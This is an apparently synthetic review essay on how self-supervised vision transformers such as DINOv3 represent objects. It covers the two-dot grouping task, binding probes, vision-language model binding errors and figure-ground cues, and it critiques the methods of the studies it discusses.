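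The 2026 readout reproduces this pattern, but it learned from human response times that already contained it. The older result is in one way stronger evidence, because its predicted times came only from the similarities between patches.

A vision transformer has no obvious equivalent of a reaction time, since it applies the same number of layers to every image. *Computing a human-like reaction time metric from stable recurrent vision models* (2023) used a recurrent network, which processes an image repeatedly and updates its state each time. Goetschalckx, Govindarajan and colleagues trained it on the two-dot task with white outlines of COCO objects on a black background, giving it the right answers but no human reaction times. It reached 98% accuracy. Activity began at the dots and gradually filled the object, and the network stayed uncertain for longer when the dots were further apart. This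 pattern resembled the human reaction times that Jeurissen's group had collected.

That network comes closer to explaining how people might do the task, though only for outlines. Goetschalckx and colleagues found that a vision transformer could also learn the task and handle harder versions of it, but they left it out of the comparison because it has no activity that spreads over time. Evidently, a system can judge the dots correctly without such activity. The 2026 correlations therefore show that DINOv3's embeddings contain information about which pairs people find hard, but they don't show whether those pairs are hard for the model in a comparable way.

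### Scoring object structure directly

A trained readout can combine scattered information into an answer, so Adeli and colleagues also devised a score, object-centricity, that needs no readout. It uses the affinity map of the patch under the central dot to measure how well similarity alone separates patches on the object from patches elsewhere.

Suppose the dot is on a mug. Two other mug patches have similarities of 0.9 and 0.5 to the dot's patch, and two background patches have 0.6 and 0.2. With a threshold of 0.8, half the mug patches pass and none of the background patches do. At 0.55, half of each pass. At 0.4, all the mug patches and half the background patches pass, and at 0.1 everything does. Plotting the share of mug patches that pass against the share of background patches that pass gives a curve, and the area under it is the score, here 0.75. The score is also the share of mug-background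 pairs in which the mug patch is more similar to the dot's patch, here three of four. A perfect map scores 1 and a random one about 0.5. Adeli and colleagues averaged the curves over all their trials before measuring the area.

DINOv3 scored highest, closely followed by DINOv2. MAE was in the middle, and the supervised models scored lower. Ranking the nine models by this score gave almost the same order as ranking them by how well they predicted human times, with a Spearman correlation of 0.95. Swapping three separate pairs of neighbouring models in a ranking would give the same correlation with the original order.

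The rank correlation fell only to 0.917 when they replaced the readout for reaction times with a linear one, which can compute much less on its own, so the readout's complexity clearly doesn't produce the relationship. They describe the ranking of models as fully preserved, but it must have changed slightly because the rank correlation changed.

Adeli and colleagues note that a higher score is not always more human-like. COCO's own masks would score a perfect 1, because every patch on the mug would be identical to every other. But they would also predict the same reaction time for every pair of dots on one object, whereas people's times depend on how far apart the dots are and which parts of the object they are on, such as the mug's handle or body.

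### Copying DINOv3's similarities

The models differ in many ways besides their patch similarities, so the correlation across them can't establish that those similarities are what matters. Adeli and colleagues therefore changed the similarities directly. They fine-tuned the last block of each of the four supervised models in the table on the usual ImageNet classification, and added a penalty on the squared difference between the model's Gram matrix and DINOv3's. The penalty was meant to make patches that were similar for DINOv3 similar for the supervised model too.

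Grouping accuracy rose by about 8 to 18 percentage points. The two transformers' predictions of human times improved from 0.59 of the noise ceiling to 0.72 and 0.70, closing about half the gap to DINOv3. The ConvNeXts improved less. Classification accuracy matched that of models fine-tuned without the extra target, so the gains didn't come from better recognition.

As a control, the researchers trained the transformers to copy DINOv3's class token instead. Their prediction of human times stayed at 0.59 and 0.58, so the supervised models' predictions were evidently not limited by a lack of knowledge about the image as a whole.

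This is the strongest evidence in the study that similarities between patches affect the match with people, because it compares each model with an altered version of itself. It doesn't isolate the role of objects, because DINOv3's Gram matrix also reflects texture, kind and position, and the supervised models copied all of these together. The control also doesn't separate the effect of similarities from that of other information about patches, because the class token gives no target for individual patches. Copying DINOv3's patch embeddings one by one might have worked just as well. Training the models to match a Gram matrix built from COCO's masks, with 1 for patches on the same object and 0 otherwise, would test whether object membership alone is enough.

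### How human-like is the match?

Adeli and colleagues conclude that self-supervised models capture object structure "in a behaviorally human-like manner". The study's design considerably weakens the part of that claim about which things people treat as one object, because the researchers inspected the images by hand and removed those in which the intended object was ambiguous. That makes sense for measuring reaction times, but it excludes cases such as a splash in the water or branches against the sky, where people differ on what counts as an object. Those cases could have tested whether a model's groupings are also less certain where people disagree.

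The students also heard a tone whenever their answer differed from COCO's labels, so someone who saw a rider's helmet as a separate object could learn within a few trials to answer otherwise. Korjoukov and colleagues also gave feedback on every trial. Because the students and the model's readout were both learning COCO's rules, the similarity between 90% and 91.9% is weak evidence that people and DINOv3 would agree without learning from those labels. Two observers with these accuracies would give the same answer on about 84% of trials even if their mistakes were independent. To show agreement beyond that level, researchers would have to check whether DINOv3 and people make mistakes on the same pairs.

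This criticism applies less to the reaction times. People could learn from the tone which answer matched COCO's labels, but not to take longer over a tiger's head than over its flank. The models also predicted differences in time within each of the four conditions, where the correct answer and the approximate distance stayed the same, so agreement with COCO's labels could not have produced those correlations by itself. DINOv3's ranged from 0.32 to 0.43, compared with 0.20 to 0.33 for the weakest ConvNeXt. Some exceed the overall figure of 0.348, probably because they use the average over all students instead of half of them. Feedback may still have changed how people did the task. It is one possible reason why distance hardly affected "different" answers here but sped them up for Biswas and colleagues' participants, who had no official answer to match.

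Fitting a readout to human times casts more doubt on the size of the correlations than on the comparison between models. The readout has over a million adjustable weights and learned from about 918 trials at a time. Testing it on other trials guards against simple memorisation, but Adeli and colleagues describe splitting the data by trial rather than by image, and every image supplies four trials with the same central dot. If the split was random, nearly every test trial had at least one training trial from the same image. The readout could then learn that people respond slowly to a particular image, whatever the reason. This could have inflated every score in the table, perhaps including the ConvNeXt's surprisingly good one. It is harder to see why it would favour DINOv3 in particular, and the object-centricity score, which involves no fitting, puts the models in nearly the same order. Keeping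 all four trials from each image on the same side of the split would show whether the scores were inflated in this way.

The sample has only nine models, and they are closely related. Three are successive generations of DINO, a fourth learned from DINOv3, and the supervised models form two near-identical pairs. The correlation of 0.95 is therefore more like a comparison between families than one across nine independent models, and any other property that separates the families would also correlate with human times.

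The amount of training data is one such property. DINOv2 was trained on about 100 times as many pictures as the standard ImageNet collection contains, and DINOv3 on more than 1,000 times as many. A fairer test of the training target compares the transformers trained on ImageNet alone, which are the original DINO (76.5% grouping accuracy), MAE (80.7%) and one of the supervised models (70.6%). The two self-supervised models still match people better than the supervised one, but by 6 to 10 points instead of 21, and MAE, the masked model, scores higher than DINO, the self-distilled one. The larger claim that DINO's kind of training makes the difference depends on later models, which also had more data and extra training targets for patches.

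All these scores come from each model's last layer, which may put supervised models at a disadvantage if they lose information about individual patches late in processing. Object-centricity in DINOv3 kept rising towards the last layers, but even there the score may not measure objects. It would also rise if patches on a cat became similar because they all belong to cats, provided there was no second cat in the picture. Li and colleagues found a similar drift with their probe, which separated neighbouring cars best in the middle layers and increasingly treated all the red cars as the same in later ones.

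## Telling the same object from the same kind of object

Suppose a photograph shows two identical red cars parked side by side. People see two separate cars, each with its own doors and tyres. A model that grouped patches by appearance would put a door with the matching door on the other car rather than with the tyres on its own car, which look different. Grouping by class would join the doors to the tyres, since all of them belong to cars, but it would also merge the two cars.

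To tell the same object from the same kind of object, a model needs both binding, which joins this door to this tyre, and individuation, which represents two cars as two objects rather than one. Individuation doesn't require knowing what the objects are. In *Capturing the objects of vision with neural networks*, Peters and Kriegeskorte (2021) repeat the well-known example of the onlookers in a Superman film, who follow a single thing in the sky while changing their minds about whether it is a bird or a plane.

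### The binding problem

The "binding problem" is the question of how a system combines the right features into objects. The psychologist Anne Treisman proposed that people solve it by attending to a location, which joins the colour, shape and other features found there. Peters and Kriegeskorte cite illusory conjunctions, in which a person combines features of different objects, as evidence that the brain has to bind features. For example, a person might see a blue circle when the display contained a blue square and a red circle.

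Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber explain why neural networks face the same problem in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (2020). If a network has one unit each for red, green, apple and pear, a red apple and a green pear activate all four units, but so do a green apple and a red pear. The network could instead have a unit for every combination, but 8 colours, 8 shapes and 10 textures would already require 640 units. Even then, two identical red apples would activate the same unit as one. Greff and colleagues similarly point out that designs with one place reserved for each category can't represent two objects of the same category.

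Some researchers have doubted that transformers can solve this problem. Li and colleagues list three arguments: transformers have no mechanism for grouping features flexibly, they lack recurrence (repeated processing that could refine a grouping), and networks of this kind can't manipulate symbols. They cite Greff and colleagues for the first argument and Peters and Kriegeskorte for the second.

Both sources give weaker support than this suggests. Greff and colleagues argue that the design and trained weights of ordinary networks largely fix where information goes, while binding needs new connections for each scene, but they also describe self-attention as a kind of "soft variable binding" because its weights depend on the input. Peters and Kriegeskorte's complaint that feedforward networks "lack any concept of an object" is about convolutional networks. A vision transformer keeps a separate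 embedding for every patch, so the red of the apple and the green of the pear don't have to be stored in one list of numbers. The model still has to identify which patches belong to the same object, and only experiments can show whether it does.

### A probe for pairs of patches

Li and colleagues trained their same-object probe on ADE20K photographs, each divided into 1,369 patches. In every round of training, they drew 64 patches at random from each image and compared them in pairs.

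The researchers tried several forms of the probe to learn how a model might store this information. The linear probe computes σ(w·x + w·y + b), where x and y are the two patches' embeddings, w is a list of learned weights, b is a learned number and σ turns any number into a probability. It scores each patch separately and adds the scores. The quadratic probe computes σ(xᵀWy + b), where W is a table of learned weights. It multiplies each number in one embedding by each number in the other and adds up the weighted products.

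This difference matters even if a model marks objects in the simplest possible way. Suppose one number in each embedding is +1 on car A and −1 on car B:

| Pair of patches | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Both on car A | +1 | +2 |
| Both on car B | +1 | −2 |
| One on each car | −1 | 0 |

The product is positive for two patches on the same car and negative for two patches on different cars, so a threshold of 0 separates the two cases. The sum for different cars lies between the two possible sums for the same car, so no single threshold on the sum can separate them. A linear probe would fail here even though the information about whether the patches belong to the same car is present.

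Plain cosine similarity could also fail to tell the two cars apart. If patches on them had the embeddings (10, 1) and (10, −1), where the first number stands for "red car", their similarity would be about 0.98. A quadratic probe can ignore the first number and use only the second.

Another version of the probe used only class. It turned each patch's embedding into probabilities for classes such as car, road and tree, then scored a pair of patches by multiplying their probabilities for each class and adding the products. Two patches that each have a probability of 0.9 for "car" score at least 0.81, even if they lie on different cars. A similar probe assigned each patch to a particular object instead of a class before comparing the patches.

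The quadratic probe was the most accurate from the middle layers of DINOv2-Large onwards. It beat a restricted version that multiplied each number in one embedding only by its counterpart in the other, which suggests that the information is spread over many dimensions. It also beat the class probe, which shows that the embeddings contain information about objects beyond their class, but this could just be each patch's position.

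Most pairs of patches lie on different objects, so a probe that always predicted "different" would be right 72.6% of the time. A trained probe can improve on this by at most 27.4 percentage points. The table shows the share of this possible gain that each model's best layer achieved. Depth runs from 0 for the first layer to 1 for the last.

| Model | Accuracy | Gain in points | Share of possible gain | Depth of best layer |
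|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | 90.2% | 17.6 | 64% | 0.78 |
| DINOv2-Giant | 88.8% | 16.2 | 59% | 0.77 |
| DINOv2-Small | 86.7% | 14.1 | 51% | 1.00 |
| Supervised (ViT-Large) | 84.2% | 11.6 | 42% | 0.39 |
| CLIP (ViT-Large) | 82.9% | 10.3 | 38% | 0.65 |
| MAE (ViT-Large) | 76.3% | 3.7 | 14% | 0.13 |

The probe could learn a good deal about objects from the embeddings produced by three quite different kinds of training, but not from MAE's. Li and colleagues also tested a rule that only applied a threshold to the distance between two patch embeddings. It reached 77.2%, slightly more than the trained probe did on MAE. Accuracy on the supervised model peaked at an early layer but changed little from layer to layer, so these results are only weak evidence that supervised models lose object information late in processing.

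The accuracy figures are weaker evidence about neighbouring cars than they seem, because random sampling gives large objects most of the weight. If an object covers half a picture, about a quarter of all pairs have both patches on it. If two cars each cover 5% of the picture, only 0.5% of pairs have one patch on each car, so a probe could merge the two cars completely and lose only half a percentage point of accuracy.

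### Where the red cars merge

Li and colleagues therefore tested the probe on a deliberately difficult image of two identical red cars, a third red car of a different make and a red boat. In the early layers of DINOv2-Large, the probe grouped patches with similar surfaces, such as those on the red cars and the boat's red hull. In the middle layers it increasingly picked out the individual car. In later layers it shifted towards grouping by class and gave high scores to pairs of patches on different red cars.

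The shift was measured in a simpler image with two identical cars and a boat. Before layer 12 of 24, pairs with one patch on each car mostly scored near 0, the correct score for patches on different objects. These scores then rose gradually, and by the last layer many were close to 1. Scores for pairs on the same car rose over the same layers, so the probe got better at grouping the parts of a car but worse at telling the two cars apart.

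Only position can distinguish patches with identical content. Li and colleagues proved that self-attention produces the same output for two such patches if the model adds the same position numbers to both. They then trained a probe to read each patch's coordinates and found that its error rose markedly at layer 21. They suggest that the model uses position to tell objects apart and later discards it to make room for information about their kind. This is probably not the whole explanation, because the cars had started to merge well before layer 21.

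A model that relies on position could still be like people in this respect. In Treisman's theory, people use location to bind features together, and Peters and Kriegeskorte explain that location is very useful for telling individual objects apart because two objects rarely occupy the same place at once. But it's possible to know where two patches are without knowing whether they belong to the same object.

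Li and colleagues took an image with four identical cars, all aligned with the patch grid in the same way, and subtracted the embedding of each patch on car A from that of the matching patch on cars B, C and D. The differences formed three clearly separate clusters, one each for cars B, C and D. They take this as a sign that each object has its own mark, stored in a few dimensions.

The same clusters would appear if the embeddings recorded only each patch's position. Suppose one number in the embedding records how far to the right a patch lies, and car B is 10 patches to the right of car A. That number would differ by 10 for every matching pair of patches on A and B, and by some other fixed amount for A and C. The clusters show that the embeddings distinguish the cars' locations, but not that they mark which patches make up a car.

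### Shuffling and injecting the signal

Li and colleagues ran their shuffling experiment at layer 18, where the probe worked best. They treated each embedding as the sum of a "feature" part and a "binding" part, b, which they extracted with the probe and shuffled. In a second experiment, they used human-drawn masks to move each patch's b towards the average for its object:

b̃ᵢ = (1 − α) b̄ + α bᵢ,

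where b̄ is the average over the object's patches. With α = 1 nothing changes, and with α = 0 all patches on an object get the same binding part.

They then trained new linear components to segment ADE20K images from the altered embeddings, once by category and once by individual object. Both scores are the average overlap with human masks. The last column is the error on DINO's training target, where lower is better.

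| Change to the binding part | Category overlap | Object overlap | DINO error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1% | 35.1% | 0.618 |
| Half shuffled | 41.0% | 31.4% | 0.659 |
| Fully shuffled | 39.2% | 28.2% | 0.675 |
| Moved halfway to the object's average | 44.9% | 36.4% | – |
| Replaced by the object's average | 43.6% | 37.0% | – |

Full shuffling reduced object overlap by about a fifth and category overlap by about a ninth, as one would expect if the binding part carried more information about individual objects than about kinds. The rise in DINO's error is more interesting because it concerns a task the model was trained on rather than a component researchers added later.

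The researchers did not shuffle another component of the same size as a control, so part of the damage may come from disturbing the embeddings in any way. The binding part also contains whatever the probe found useful, which may include position and colour. The injection results are weaker evidence still, because the average comes from human masks and so the new components already contain part of the answer. Even with this help, object overlap rose by only about two points.

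Li and colleagues also looked for signs that the model uses the signal to direct attention. In the middle layers, patches with higher same-object scores tended to attend more to each other, but the correlations were only 0.16 and 0.20 in the two examples they show.

### Binding that fades with distance

In *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, Singal (2026) tested whether a probe of the same quadratic form succeeds mainly by joining neighbouring patches. He trained it on equal numbers of same-object and different-object pairs, then measured how often it classified two patches of one object as the same object as the distance between them varied.

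On large objects, the figure for DINOv3 was 0.74 when the patches were less than three patches apart, 0.60 at six to ten, and 0.50 beyond 22. The curves for smaller objects were nearly the same over the distances they could contain. Singal fitted the decline with

P(same | d) = a·e^(−d/λ) + c,

where d is the distance in patches, λ sets how quickly binding fades and c is a floor that remains at any distance. On COCO photographs, λ was about 5.5 and c about 0.43. If a is 0.3, the formula gives 0.73 for patches right next to each other, 0.54 at a distance of 5.5 and 0.44 at 16.5, close to what Singal measured.

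The value of λ depended on the probe and on how he grouped the distances, but the decline appeared with three types of probe, in DINOv2 and DINOv3, and on both ADE20K and COCO. It also appeared in CLIP. In MAE, the probe was barely better than chance, so there was almost no binding that could decline with distance.

The decline helps explain why the probe did better on small objects than on large ones. For pairs of patches on the same object, it was right 97.5% of the time when the object covered two to four patches, but only 61.6% of the time when it covered 64 or more. Large objects contain many pairs of patches that are far apart, and the probe often failed to assign these to the same object. It may therefore group the patches of a bus that fills the picture less reliably than those of a distant pedestrian.

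Singal links the floor to object class. The probe was less likely to separate patches on two different objects if the objects were of the same class. This deficit was 13.5 points in DINOv2 and 12.5 in DINOv3, and it hardly changed when he compared only pairs at similar distances or on objects of similar size. With a classifier based on plain cosine similarity, the deficit was 4.8 points in DINOv2 and 6.0 in DINOv3. On COCO, the probe's deficit was 10.5 points overall, but 27.8 for objects smaller than 24 patches.

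He concludes that the binding signal partly reflects an object's class, beyond similarity in features. The probe's training could instead explain the result. Its different-object pairs took patches from any two objects in an image, and most pairs probably combined different classes, such as a car and a tree. A probe can do well on such pairs by detecting a difference in class, but it will then do badly at telling two cars apart. Training it on many pairs of different objects from the same class would show how much of this difficulty comes from the model.

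The deficits of 12 to 13 points are also the largest that Singal found among the four layers he tested in each model. In DINOv2, the deficit was 6.7 points about a quarter of the way through the network, 13.5 in the middle and 4.0 at the end. This is hard to reconcile with the red-car test, in which confusion between identical cars was greatest in the last layer. The tests differ in important ways, since ordinary cars in a photograph are rarely identical and Singal measured a difference between two error rates. Still, the evidence for a late shift from instance to class comes from a few artificial images, and Singal's results don't show that it happens generally.

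The probe also grouped parts with the objects they belong to. It grouped a patch on a mug's handle with a patch elsewhere on the mug as readily as any two patches on the mug, and far more readily than patches on unrelated objects. This matches how people usually use the word "mug", but the probe may have learned it from the annotations, which normally include the handle in the mug's mask.

### Object identity, or nearness plus kind?

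Most of these results would also fit a simple rule that joins two patches if they are near each other and belong to the same kind of thing. This rule would do well on ordinary photographs, but it would fail to join distant patches of a large bus and would wrongly join patches from neighbouring cars. It would join a handle to a mug as long as the handle's embedding encoded that it was part of a mug.

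Li and colleagues' best evidence against this rule comes from a photograph of overlapping deer. Their probe, applied to layer 18 of DINOv2-Large, distinguished the deer from one another and grouped separated regions of the same deer. It would be hard to get this result from nearness and kind alone, because parts of different deer can be closer together than parts of the same one. But this is a single picture, and the paper doesn't report how often the probe succeeds in such cases.

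A better test would use pairs of patches that are equally far apart and all lie on cars. Half the pairs would have both patches on the same car, and the other half would have them on two different cars. Nearness and kind would be the same in both halves, so the simple rule would do no better than chance. Neither Li and colleagues nor Singal reports this comparison. Singal matched pairs by distance, but only to compare pairs on two objects of the same class with pairs on two objects of different classes.

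Models can also differ in how strongly their features reflect nearness or kind. Engstler, Melas-Kyriazi and Rupprecht (2023), in *Understanding Self-Supervised Features for Learning Unsupervised Instance Segmentation*, clustered patches by their last-layer keys and measured how well the clusters recovered COCO's object masks. When an object was the only one of its class in the picture, DINO did better than MAE (21.0% against 16.8%). With two of the same class, MAE did better (8.6% against 5.9%), and with three its score was nearly twice DINO's (6.3% against 3.3%).

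Engstler and colleagues found that MAE's clusters tended to divide the picture by location, which probably explains its advantage. Two cars are usually in different places, so dividing the picture into areas often separates them even if the model doesn't represent each car as a unit. This would reconcile the advantage with MAE's poor result in Li and colleagues' test. DINO's clusters had cleaner outlines but were more likely to merge things of the same kind. All the scores for repeated objects were low, so neither model's last-layer keys made individual objects easy to recover by this method.

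Reaction times in the two-dot task suggest that people also rely on nearness and kind. The difference is that people can usually tell two adjacent cars apart even when both cues suggest that they are one. The evidence so far shows that at least some layers of vision transformers contain much of the information needed to determine object identity, but not that the models represent identity separately from nearness and kind.

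### When vision-language models mix up features

Vision-language models combine an image network with a language model to answer questions about pictures. Their answers show whether the whole system can use what the image network represents. Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, asked such a model to describe scenes containing triplets of objects with shared features, such as a red square, a blue circle and a red circle. Its descriptions became less accurate as the number of triplets rose. Counting, visual search and reasoning by analogy showed similar trends.

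Such mistakes could mean that the image network never bound the features, or that the rest of the system failed to use the binding. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, measured what the image network contains. Their test images had 18 coloured shapes, drawn from the 36 possible combinations of six colours and six shapes. A list of the colours and shapes in an image doesn't reveal which 18 combinations are present. They therefore defined binding information as the reduction in uncertainty about which combinations an image contains:

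I(O; Z) = H(O) − H(O | Z).

H(O), the uncertainty before seeing the model's embeddings Z, was 39.9 bits. H(O | Z) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing them.

The best probe recovered 19.4 bits, or 48.5%, of the binding information from DINOv2-Large's class token, while a probe on the patch embeddings recovered 36.8 bits, or 92.2%. Summarising the image in one embedding therefore made about half of the binding information hard or impossible to recover. Products again mattered, as a linear probe on the class token recovered only 5.7 bits, compared with 17.9 for a quadratic one.

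Vision-language models usually receive the patch embeddings, so the information is often available to them. But this kind of binding is fairly easy, because the shapes did not overlap and a probe only had to find a patch that was both red and square. No combination appeared twice, so the probe never had to tell apart two objects of the same kind. Huang and colleagues also point out that their probes don't show whether a model uses the information.

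Something that makes one kind of binding harder does not necessarily make another harder. After accounting for object size, Singal found that occlusion had no clear effect on whether his probe joined patches. In Huang and colleagues' computer-generated scenes, more occlusion made it harder to recover which features went together, and the share of binding information fell from 58.7% to 45.0%. Singal's probe compared two patches directly, while Huang and colleagues' embeddings for this test combined the class token with an average over all patches, which mixes the objects' features together.

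CLIP's failures also seem to come from a mismatch between its image and text networks. *How can embedding models bind concepts? (2026)* reports that probes can often recover which features belong together from either network's embeddings, but that the two networks don't learn a shared way of binding features. CLIP can therefore match a picture of a red square and a blue circle to the caption "a blue square and a red circle", even though its image embedding distinguishes the two scenes. Models of the same type did learn to bind features in new combinations when they were trained from scratch on artificial scenes with enough variety.

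In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) traced errors to interference between similar objects. In Qwen2.5-VL, an open model with about 8 billion weights, the embedding of a green T was moderately similar to those of a green L and a red T. When the model searched for a green T, it directed most of its attention to distractors that shared either the target's colour or its shape. Representing colour and shape separately helps a model handle new combinations but also makes similar objects easier to confuse.

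The researchers then trained one version of the model to point at objects one by one, writing out each object's coordinates, colour and shape before answering, and a second version to answer directly. Both became nearly perfect at finding a single target among 50 objects. When the pictures contained several targets, which should have made the task easier, only the pointing version still did well. The researchers infer that the other version had learned statistical shortcuts instead of how to search.

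Pointing also helped with counting. After training on pictures with at most 10 objects, the pointing version could count 11 to 15, while the direct version's accuracy fell to 0% above 10. This is weaker evidence about binding, because the direct version never saw an answer above 10 in training and may therefore not have produced one. On real photographs, both versions struggled even with counts they had been trained on.

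Pointing resembles how Treisman thought people avoid binding errors, by attending to one place at a time. Haputhanthri and colleagues found that something similar happens inside Molmo, another open model, which its developers had trained to point. When they replaced the attention pattern for one object with the pattern for another, the model became more likely to write the second object's coordinates. The effect was strongest in layer 19, where a few attention heads produced it.

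Researchers have also reduced errors without training a model to point. *Visual Structures Helps Visual Reasoning (2025)* reports that adding visual structure to the input raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy from 0.80 to 0.86 when it searched three-dimensional scenes of 20 to 50 objects. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so their error rates are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

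*The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models (2026)* provides the clearest evidence that a vision-language model uses information from its image network to keep objects apart. It finds that these models link objects to their positions mainly through a signal about spatial order, most of which comes from the image network. Strengthening this signal corrected errors in this linking on natural images, so the information was already present but too weak for the rest of the system to use reliably.

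## Which visual cues models use to find and complete shapes

Position helps a model tell two mugs apart, but it doesn't show where either mug ends. To find the edges, a model could use the change from smooth ceramic to woven cloth, the unbroken curve of the rim, or the tablecloth surrounding the mug on every side. These cues usually agree in photographs, so a model can draw the same outlines as people while relying on different cues. It can then draw different outlines in unusual images, such as one of a mug knitted from the same wool as the tablecloth.

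### Texture and shape

Early tests suggested that models and people relied on different cues. In a 2019 paper, Robert Geirhos and colleagues compared the two on pictures whose shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People mostly named the shape, while convolutional networks trained on ImageNet mostly named the texture. In 2023, Biscione and Bowers reported mixed evidence that networks use Gestalt cues to group elements as people do.

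The usual score for the conflicting pictures, shape bias, is the number of shape answers divided by the total number of shape and texture answers. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) object in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* that this score is relative. Suppose a network gives 20 shape answers and 20 texture answers on 100 pictures and gets the rest wrong. Its shape bias is 50%. If new training reduces its texture answers to 5 but leaves its shape answers at 20, its shape bias rises to 80%, even though it recognises shapes no better than before.

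Their alternative uses visual anagrams. An image generator produces 16 square pieces that form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. The network has to name both pictures correctly from nine categories, so random guessing succeeds for about one pair in 81. A network that only registered which pieces were present would give both pictures the same name and score zero.

The best of the 86 models came close to the human score, but the range was wide. Two vision transformers of the same design both classified about 75% of ImageNet photographs correctly, but on the anagrams the supervised one scored 23.6% and the SigLIP one, trained on images and text, scored 77.8%. A DINOv2 model scored 61.1%. Three techniques that raise shape bias had little or no effect on the anagram score. The paper's quoted scores are all multiples of 1/72, which suggests that the test had only 72 pairs and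 that the sampling error for DINOv2 was about six percentage points. An error of that size is too small to explain the gap between the supervised model and SigLIP.

A network might also solve the anagrams just by recognising features at the seams where two pieces meet. Doshi and colleagues checked this with BagNets, networks that only combine information from small areas, at most 33 pixels wide. The best BagNet classified 61% of ImageNet photographs correctly but solved only 5.5% of the anagrams, so features at the seams don't seem to be enough to solve them.

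The researchers also restricted attention inside DINOv2. The anagram score fell sharply when each patch could attend only to patches one or two steps away, especially if the restriction applied to the middle layers, but hardly changed when each patch could attend only to more distant ones. DINOv2 evidently uses distant parts of the picture to recognise these shapes. Each picture contains only one animal, however, so the test doesn't show whether the model would treat two wolves as separate objects.

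### Figure and ground without texture

A network that names objects by their texture might still use shape to separate them from the background. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* tested this by training linear probes to classify patches as figure or ground in photographs with one dominant object. It then applied the probes, without further training, to images with controlled cues.

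One set of images kept the outlines from the photographs but filled the object and the background with random textures or plain colours. Some versions also split the object into two differently textured halves. The other sets each isolated a single cue: a random shape surrounded by background, a curve that divides the picture into a convex and a concave side, winding stripes of constant width, and columns, some with mirror-symmetrical edges.

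The researchers compared the probes with several simple rules. One rule used only a patch's position, because photographers tend to put the object in the middle. Others used the exact regions to identify the figure by its size or how central it was. The table gives the most successful rule for each set.

| Test images | Range over 25 models | Median | Best simple rule | Role of the cue in human vision |
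|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 95.8–98.2% | 97.4% | 92.4% | – |
| Textures replaced | 85.8–98.6% | 95.4% | 94.4% | – |
| Surroundedness | 78.7–98.6% | 95.0% | 72.1% | Strong |
| Convexity | 55.5–73.0% | 63.2% | 55.0% | Strong |
| Parallelism | 49.8–65.2% | 53.5% | 62.7% | Recognised |
| Symmetry | 50.1–56.7% | 51.1% | 52.3% | Disputed |

Replacing the textures did surprisingly little harm, but this result is weaker than it looks because choosing the figure by size alone was right 94.4% of the time, more often than 9 of the 25 probes. The test of surroundedness is more convincing. Most probes still found the figure, even though the shapes had no recognisable outline and no rule about size could work well, since some shapes covered more than half the picture and others less than a quarter.

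Convexity had a clear but much smaller effect. On the parallel stripes, only two models beat the size rule. Some models favoured the stripes more in later layers than in the layer the researchers had selected using photographs. The size rule doesn't explain this, so the role of parallelism remains uncertain. Symmetry made almost no difference.

The embeddings can contain information about a cue even when the scores are low. When the researchers trained new probes directly on the images for each cue, accuracy reached 88% to 98% for convexity, 78% to 92% for parallelism, and 61% to 82% for symmetry. The models therefore encode which side of a curve is convex, but this information is only weakly connected to whatever marks the figure in photographs.

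The order of the cues resembles accounts of human vision, in which surroundedness and convexity matter a great deal and psychologists still argue about symmetry. But the researchers didn't show their images to people, so a median of 63% for convexity might be close to what people would get with the same curves, or far below it.

### Joining fragments into a contour

Most contours in ordinary scenes have gaps, because other things stand in front of them. People join the visible pieces easily, particularly when the pieces line up. In *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025), Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues measured this ability in 50 people and 1,038 models. They reduced pictures of everyday objects to fragments along the contours and varied the number of fragments. The fragments were either short line segments, which show the direction of the contour, or dots, which do not.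 People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose the object's name from 12 options.

In curves fitted to the results, people were about 83% correct with all the fragments present and 52% correct with about a third of them. Existing models that named the objects without extra training scored about 15% and 11%, compared with 8% for guessing. After the researchers trained a readout on 120 similar images, the models reached about 44% and 35%. GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model from 2024, was one exception, coming close to human accuracy without a trained readout. The other models' low scores therefore don't show how well the best systems of late 2026 would do.

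Both people and models did better on pictures made of segments than on pictures made of dots. Lonnqvist and colleagues call this difference the integration bias. It is more informative than accuracy alone because both kinds of picture look equally unlike photographs, so a model that did badly only because the style was unfamiliar should do badly on both. The bias increased with the number of images in a model's training set (a correlation of 0.59), and so did accuracy (0.81). Models with a larger bias were also more accurate. Part of this relationship is unavoidable, because a model that fails on both kinds of picture will have a bias near zero.

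The researchers conclude that models learn to integrate contours from data. Neuroscientists have traditionally attributed this ability in humans to sideways connections between neurons in the first visual area of the cortex, but these networks have no such connections. To test whether contour integration also affects the use of shape, Lonnqvist and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on both ordinary and fragmented photographs. Some of these networks developed a stronger shape bias than a larger network that Geirhos's group had trained specifically to have one, although they became slightly worse at recognising full-colour pictures.

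### Filling in hidden parts

Besides joining visible pieces, people fill in missing parts of shapes. They perceive a plate as round when a mug hides part of it. In the Kanizsa triangle, three discs with wedges cut out give the impression of a bright triangle whose sides aren't in the picture.

Networks with quite different designs show some evidence of completion. Biscione and colleagues compared a partly hidden shape with one that had a notch of the same outline. If a network completes the hidden shape, it should embed that shape closer to the whole shape than it embeds the notched one. The results fitted this prediction in 15 networks.

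Masked autoencoders (MAEs) are especially useful for studying completion because they draw what they predict in the missing area. Their internal activity can also be examined. In *From Local Cues to Global Percepts*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) took the activations of certain attention heads in an MAE, reduced them to the three directions along which they varied most, and displayed these as colours. A triangle appeared in the colours when the discs of the Kanizsa figure were in the right positions, but not when they were badly aligned.

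They used a similar display to study convexity. One direction in the activations separated objects from background in 1,495 photographs. In drawings where a convex and a concave region competed, the convex region fell on the object side of that direction. Adding a border did not change this result in two drawings but reversed it in a third, which the researchers interpret as sensitivity to the wider context.

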